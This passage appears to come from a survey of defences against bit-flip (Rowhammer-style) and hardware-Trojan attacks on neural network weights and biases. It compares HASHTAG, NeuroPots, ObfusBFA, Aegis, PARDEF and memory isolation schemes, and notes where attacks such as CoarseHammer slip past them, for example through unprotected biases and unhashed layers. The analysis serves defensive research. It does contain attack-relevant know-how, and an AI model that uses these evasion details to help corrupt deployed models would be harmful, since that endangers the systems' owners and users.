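*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) checks all the weights in a layer, but only for the most sensitive layers. To find these, it estimates how much the loss would change if a parameter *p* changed sign. The resulting sensitivity is proportional to (*p* × ∂*L*/∂*p*)², and each layer's score is the average of its five most sensitive parameters. For each of the highest-scoring layers, it stores an 8-bit hash, a short number calculated from all the layer's weights. Changing one weight always changes the hash, but changing several has a 1 in 256 chance of leaving it the same.

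Checking one to five layers was enough for HASHTAG to detect all 50 attacks on each of six networks, with no false alarms. The paper states that the attacker knows which layers have a hash, but the attack it tested was an ordinary gradient search that was not designed to avoid those layers. In ResNet-18, HASHTAG checks two of the 21 layers, so an informed attacker could search the other 19. This would probably take more bit flips, but the experiments do not show how many.

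In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) instead try to lure the attacker with "honey neurons", decoys that look like good targets, and check those for changes. According to *Crossfire* (2025), the faster of their two methods scales up a neuron's output by a factor γ and adjusts the weights applied to that output so that the neuron's contribution to the next layer stays the same. The slope for a weight is proportional to its input, so the slopes for those weights become γ times as steep, and a gradient search is more likely to choose those weights.

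According to Yan and colleagues, NeuroPots stopped 93.3% of attacks and added 9.7% to the running time. It also needs protected memory for clean copies of the decoy weights. *Crossfire* criticises NeuroPots for choosing decoys at random, which can miss important neurons or include inactive ones. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) describes a training method that leaves fewer fragile parameters. It reports that networks trained this way need 60–80% fewer decoys for the same protection, which might reduce the overhead.

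An attacker who doesn't use gradients has no particular reason to choose the bits these defences protect. Galil and colleagues report that their attack, which ranks weights by size, fully or largely bypassed the representative defences they tried. CoarseHammer flips bits in the 32-bit biases instead of the weights. Random flips in biases are strong enough to count as an attack, although those in 8-bit weights are too weak. Li and colleagues are therefore only partly right to call random flips too weak, as are Javaheripi and Koushanfar, who exclude them for the same reason.

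Abumandour and colleagues did not test CoarseHammer against RADAR, HASHTAG or NeuroPots, so the claim that it evades them is based only on how those defenses work. The argument is convincing for RADAR, which adds up 8-bit weights. It is less certain for HASHTAG, which may check the early layers, where most of CoarseHammer's targets are. A flipped bias there would change the hash if the hash covers biases, but Javaheripi and Koushanfar's example calculation includes only the kernels.

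Closing this gap would probably take little memory. Once the normalization has been merged into the convolutions, a ResNet-18 for ten classes has 4,810 biases, about 19 KB in total. An owner could keep two spare copies and use whichever value appears in at least two of the three, for less than 40 KB of extra memory. CoarseHammer is hard to stop with existing defences mainly because they leave out the biases. Protecting them would force the attacker to target the weights instead, where knowledge of the network matters much more. An attacker could still target other small but important numbers, such as the scaling factors that Gongye and Fei studied, so those would need copies too.

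### Moving the parameters

Defenders can also move the parameters so that an attacker's list of harmful bits goes out of date. If a layer's kernels are reordered and the next layer's weights are reordered to match, the network still gives the same answers. *HammerDodger*, by Gongye, Luo and colleagues, shuffles the channels in this way while the network is in use, and also monitors the class scores for signs of an attack. Yan and colleagues put the added running time at 0.8%.

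ObfusBFA's dummy layers and neurons have a similar effect, because they shift the real weights to new positions. To protect code, it inserts instructions that do nothing. Yan and colleagues assume the attacker knows the original network and how the defence works, but not the random numbers that determine the new positions. The table shows some of their results for attacks on weights. "Success" is the share of targeted attacks that produced the intended error.

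| Attack | Network | Bits flipped | Without ObfusBFA | With ObfusBFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 11.5% accuracy | 82.5% accuracy |
| Untargeted | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10 | 0.1% accuracy | 75.9% accuracy |
| Targeted | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 99.7% success | 21.4% success |
| Targeted | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 7 | 99.99% success | 0.11% success |

ObfusBFA preserved the networks' full accuracy in every test against FrameFlip and the attack by Chen and colleagues on compiled programs. The samples in these tests may have been small, since ResNet-50 scored between 85% and 91.7% on ImageNet before the attacks, but only 75.8% in the tests on weights. When the attacker flipped more bits to make up for the unknown positions, accuracy still did not fall, but programs crashed or timed out more often, which would be a problem for an owner whose service has to stay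 available.

An attacker might eventually work out the new layout, so Yan and colleagues suggest changing it about every ten minutes. Building a new version of the library takes less than a second.

ObfusBFA relies on the assumption that random flips do almost no harm. So does *DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which swaps data around inside the memory chip so that chosen flips do no more harm than random ones. But an attack on the biases needs only a flip at a random place in a bias array.

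Abumandour and colleagues therefore argue that CoarseHammer would get past both HammerDodger and ObfusBFA. This seems right for HammerDodger, since shuffling the channels only puts the same biases in a different order. ObfusBFA might do better than they suggest. It changes the sizes of the arrays, and in the attack on a real server, CoarseHammer used those sizes to predict where the biases would be in memory. A random number of dummy neurons could make that prediction wrong. Neither team tested CoarseHammer against ObfusBFA.

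### Limiting feature maps and adding exits

Some defences limit the damage from flipped bits rather than prevent the flips. Hong and colleagues limited how large the values in a feature map could become. They tried a fixed limit of 6 and a separate limit for each layer, equal to the largest value the layer produced on normal images.

| Network | Limit | Accuracy before any attack | Parameters vulnerable to a single flip |
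|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader | None | 98.1% | 50.2% |
| Digit reader, trained with the limit | 6 | 98.2% | 1.4% |
| AlexNet | None | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | 6 | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | Set for each layer | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | None | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | 6 | 38.6% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | Set for each layer | 64.3% | 12.1% |

The limits set for each layer give most of the benefit without reducing accuracy. Even so, 12.1% of VGG16's parameters stay vulnerable, so a blind attacker has about a 0.4% chance of success with each flip. The attacker would need around 180 flips for an even chance of at least one success, compared with about 52 without the limits. Very vulnerable memory can supply that many flips, so the limits slow the attacker but may not stop the attack.

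These networks used floating-point numbers. Abumandour and colleagues tested Ranger, a defence that works in much the same way, on their six 8-bit CNNs, and CoarseHammer succeeded exactly as often as it had without Ranger. An 8-bit network already confines its feature maps to the 8-bit range, and in 91% of the layers they examined, Ranger's limits were the ends of that range. In those layers, a channel that a flipped bias has pushed to one end of the range is still within Ranger's limits.

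Stricter limits for every channel, applied all the way to the class scores, helped only ResNet-50, where CoarseHammer's success rate fell from 89.8% to 66.5%. On the other five CNNs, it was still at least 96.8%.

*Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the network several exits, each with its own small classifier, and picks exits at random for each input. A fault in one layer affects only the exits after it, so an attacker who corrupts a late layer often misses the exit that gives the answer. When the attacker used a gradient search, Aegis multiplied the number of bit flips needed to reduce accuracy to random guessing by up to 38.4.

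Abumandour and colleagues found that the defense did far less against CoarseHammer. On ResNet-18, the median number of bit flips the attack needed rose from 4 to 6, and every run still reduced the network to random-guess accuracy. Most of CoarseHammer's targets are in early layers whose outputs feed at least eight of the nine exits. Training the exits to withstand CoarseHammer's own flips raised the median to 10, but 99% of runs still succeeded. These tests assumed that the attacker could flip any chosen bit, so the extra flips might matter more in real memory.

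Reducing each weight to a single bit has the same weakness. According to Abumandour and colleagues, it raises the average number of bit flips that a gradient search needs on ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. But it leaves the biases at high precision, because reducing them too would lower accuracy too much.

### Protection that does not depend on what the attacker knows

A check on all of a network's parameters would catch a changed bias as well as a changed weight, and the owner would not have to predict how the attacker chooses targets. The standard checksum that Li and colleagues compared with RADAR added about 10% to ResNet-18's running time, which gives a rough idea of the overhead. Deep-Dup corrupts weights on their way to the chip, so only a check on the copy that arrives would detect the fault. A parameter check would miss a pulse that changes one value in a feature map, because the parameters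 stay the same.

Code needs separate protection. An owner could check a shared library in memory against a hash kept somewhere safe, which should reveal FrameFlip's altered instruction. Chen, Yuan and colleagues designed BitShield for compiled networks because they found that defences for ordinary networks could not protect compiled ones. According to Yan and colleagues, BitShield calculates gradients while the program runs and stops the program if the gradients leave their normal range. In their comparison, it stopped 97.9% of attacks and added 8.2% to the running time. They note that it does not cover shared libraries or work for quantized networks, where those gradients are unavailable.

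Memory with error correction can repair a single flipped bit in a block of data, but Rowhammer attacks have succeeded on such memory. Galil and colleagues note that protecting many parameters takes stronger codes with more overhead. They suggest keeping several copies of every sign bit and taking a majority vote, which has less overhead. For 8-bit weights, two extra copies of each sign bit would increase storage by a quarter. Protecting only the largest 1% of weights, which was enough to stop a gradient search on ResNet-18, would increase it by a quarter of a percent, but would not protect against an attack on the biases.

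Some systems stop Rowhammer from reaching another program's data. Abumandour and colleagues describe two that would stop CoarseHammer. Citadel keeps different programs' data physically apart in memory and uses 7.2% more memory on average. ZebRAM puts an unused guard row on each side of every row of data so that bit flips land there harmlessly, but this can take up to 50% of the memory. Both protect the network whether or not the attacker knows its weights.

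Newer memory may make Rowhammer itself harder. JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, has added Per-Row Activation Counting to the specification for DDR5, the successor to DDR4. The memory counts how often programs access each row, so it can act before the neighbouring rows lose too much charge. Owners of older machines would need new hardware to benefit. If the counting reduced the number of flips without preventing them all, it would protect better against gradient searches than against CoarseHammer, which can use almost any flip in a bias.

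None of these memory defences would detect a Trojan in an outsourced circuit. The circuit's size may not reveal one either, because FeSHI and HAMLOCK add little hardware, and an owner who has no clean version of the same design cannot tell whether the circuit is unusually large. Odetola and colleagues mention several programs that detect backdoors while a network runs. One of them, STRIP, checks for a mark that has the same effect in any image, but FeSHI uses no such mark.

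An owner who could afford it might order the same layers from two unrelated suppliers and compare their outputs on every real input. Two Trojans with separately chosen triggers would rarely activate on the same image, so a disagreement would reveal at least one of them. This would double the hardware for those layers but would not require the owner to hide anything.

### A defence against several kinds of parameter attack

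Most of these methods deal with a few flipped bits. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) proposes a defence, PARDEF, that also covers small changes to many parameters and coordinated changes to whole channels or layers. PARDEF reorders and rescales the channels according to a secret key without changing the network's answers. It then stores the weights in an error-correcting code, which can repair some changes. It also uses more computation on answers for which the network's confidence is low.

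The first part replaces a layer's weights *W* with

*W̃* = *P* × *W* × *Q*<sup>−1</sup>,

where *P* and *Q* reorder and rescale the layer's output and input channels. The neighbouring layers undo the change. In tests with ResNet and VGG networks on three sets of small images, Duan and colleagues report that PARDEF lowered the success rate of all three kinds of attack without retraining the networks.

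PARDEF's threat model covers only attackers who change the stored file before the network is loaded. It excludes bit flips in a running program, so PARDEF as described is not a defence against DeepHammer or CoarseHammer. An owner could detect any change to a stored file with an ordinary digital signature. PARDEF's advantage over a signature is that it may keep the network working after a change, which matters when the owner has no clean copy at hand.

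The secret key may also contribute less than it seems. Duan and colleagues assume an attacker who can read all the final weights *W̃* and calculate gradients from them. Such an attacker can run a new search on the reordered network without knowing the original order. The key mainly defeats an attacker who uses a list of targets from the original network, so the error-correcting code probably provides most of the protection against a better-informed one.

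### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Yan and colleagues compare ObfusBFA to such a system, because the method is public and only the random positions are secret.

A network's architecture is a poor secret for a defence to rely on. Many owners use a published architecture, and side channels can reveal others. An owner whose architecture leaks has to design and train another network, which may leak in the same way. The weights are harder to steal, but they are not easy to replace either. This suggests that a defence should assume the attacker knows both the architecture and the weights, and should rely on small secrets that the owner can easily change. ObfusBFA, for example, can replace its random positions in seconds.

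Secrecy does not have to be a perfect defence to be useful, because it can make an attack slower, more expensive or easier to notice. This is especially true for targeted attacks. In Hong and colleagues' digit reader, parameters that can lower overall accuracy by more than a tenth are nearly 80 times as common as those that can make it misread one chosen 4 as a 6 without much other damage. Yan and colleagues likewise attribute ObfusBFA's results against targeted attacks to the greater precision these attacks need. Even when their attacker flipped all the bits near each expected position, the targeted attacks failed more than 90% of the time on almost every network.

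Secrecy protects less against an attacker who just wants the network to fail than against one who wants a particular error. The first can attack the biases or a shared library instead of the weights, and the hidden details hardly matter there. The second has fewer alternatives. If the attacker doesn't know the weights, the Memory Trojan can force a chosen class only if a chip supplier is dishonest, and Deep-Dup can target a class only after thousands of trials on the victim.
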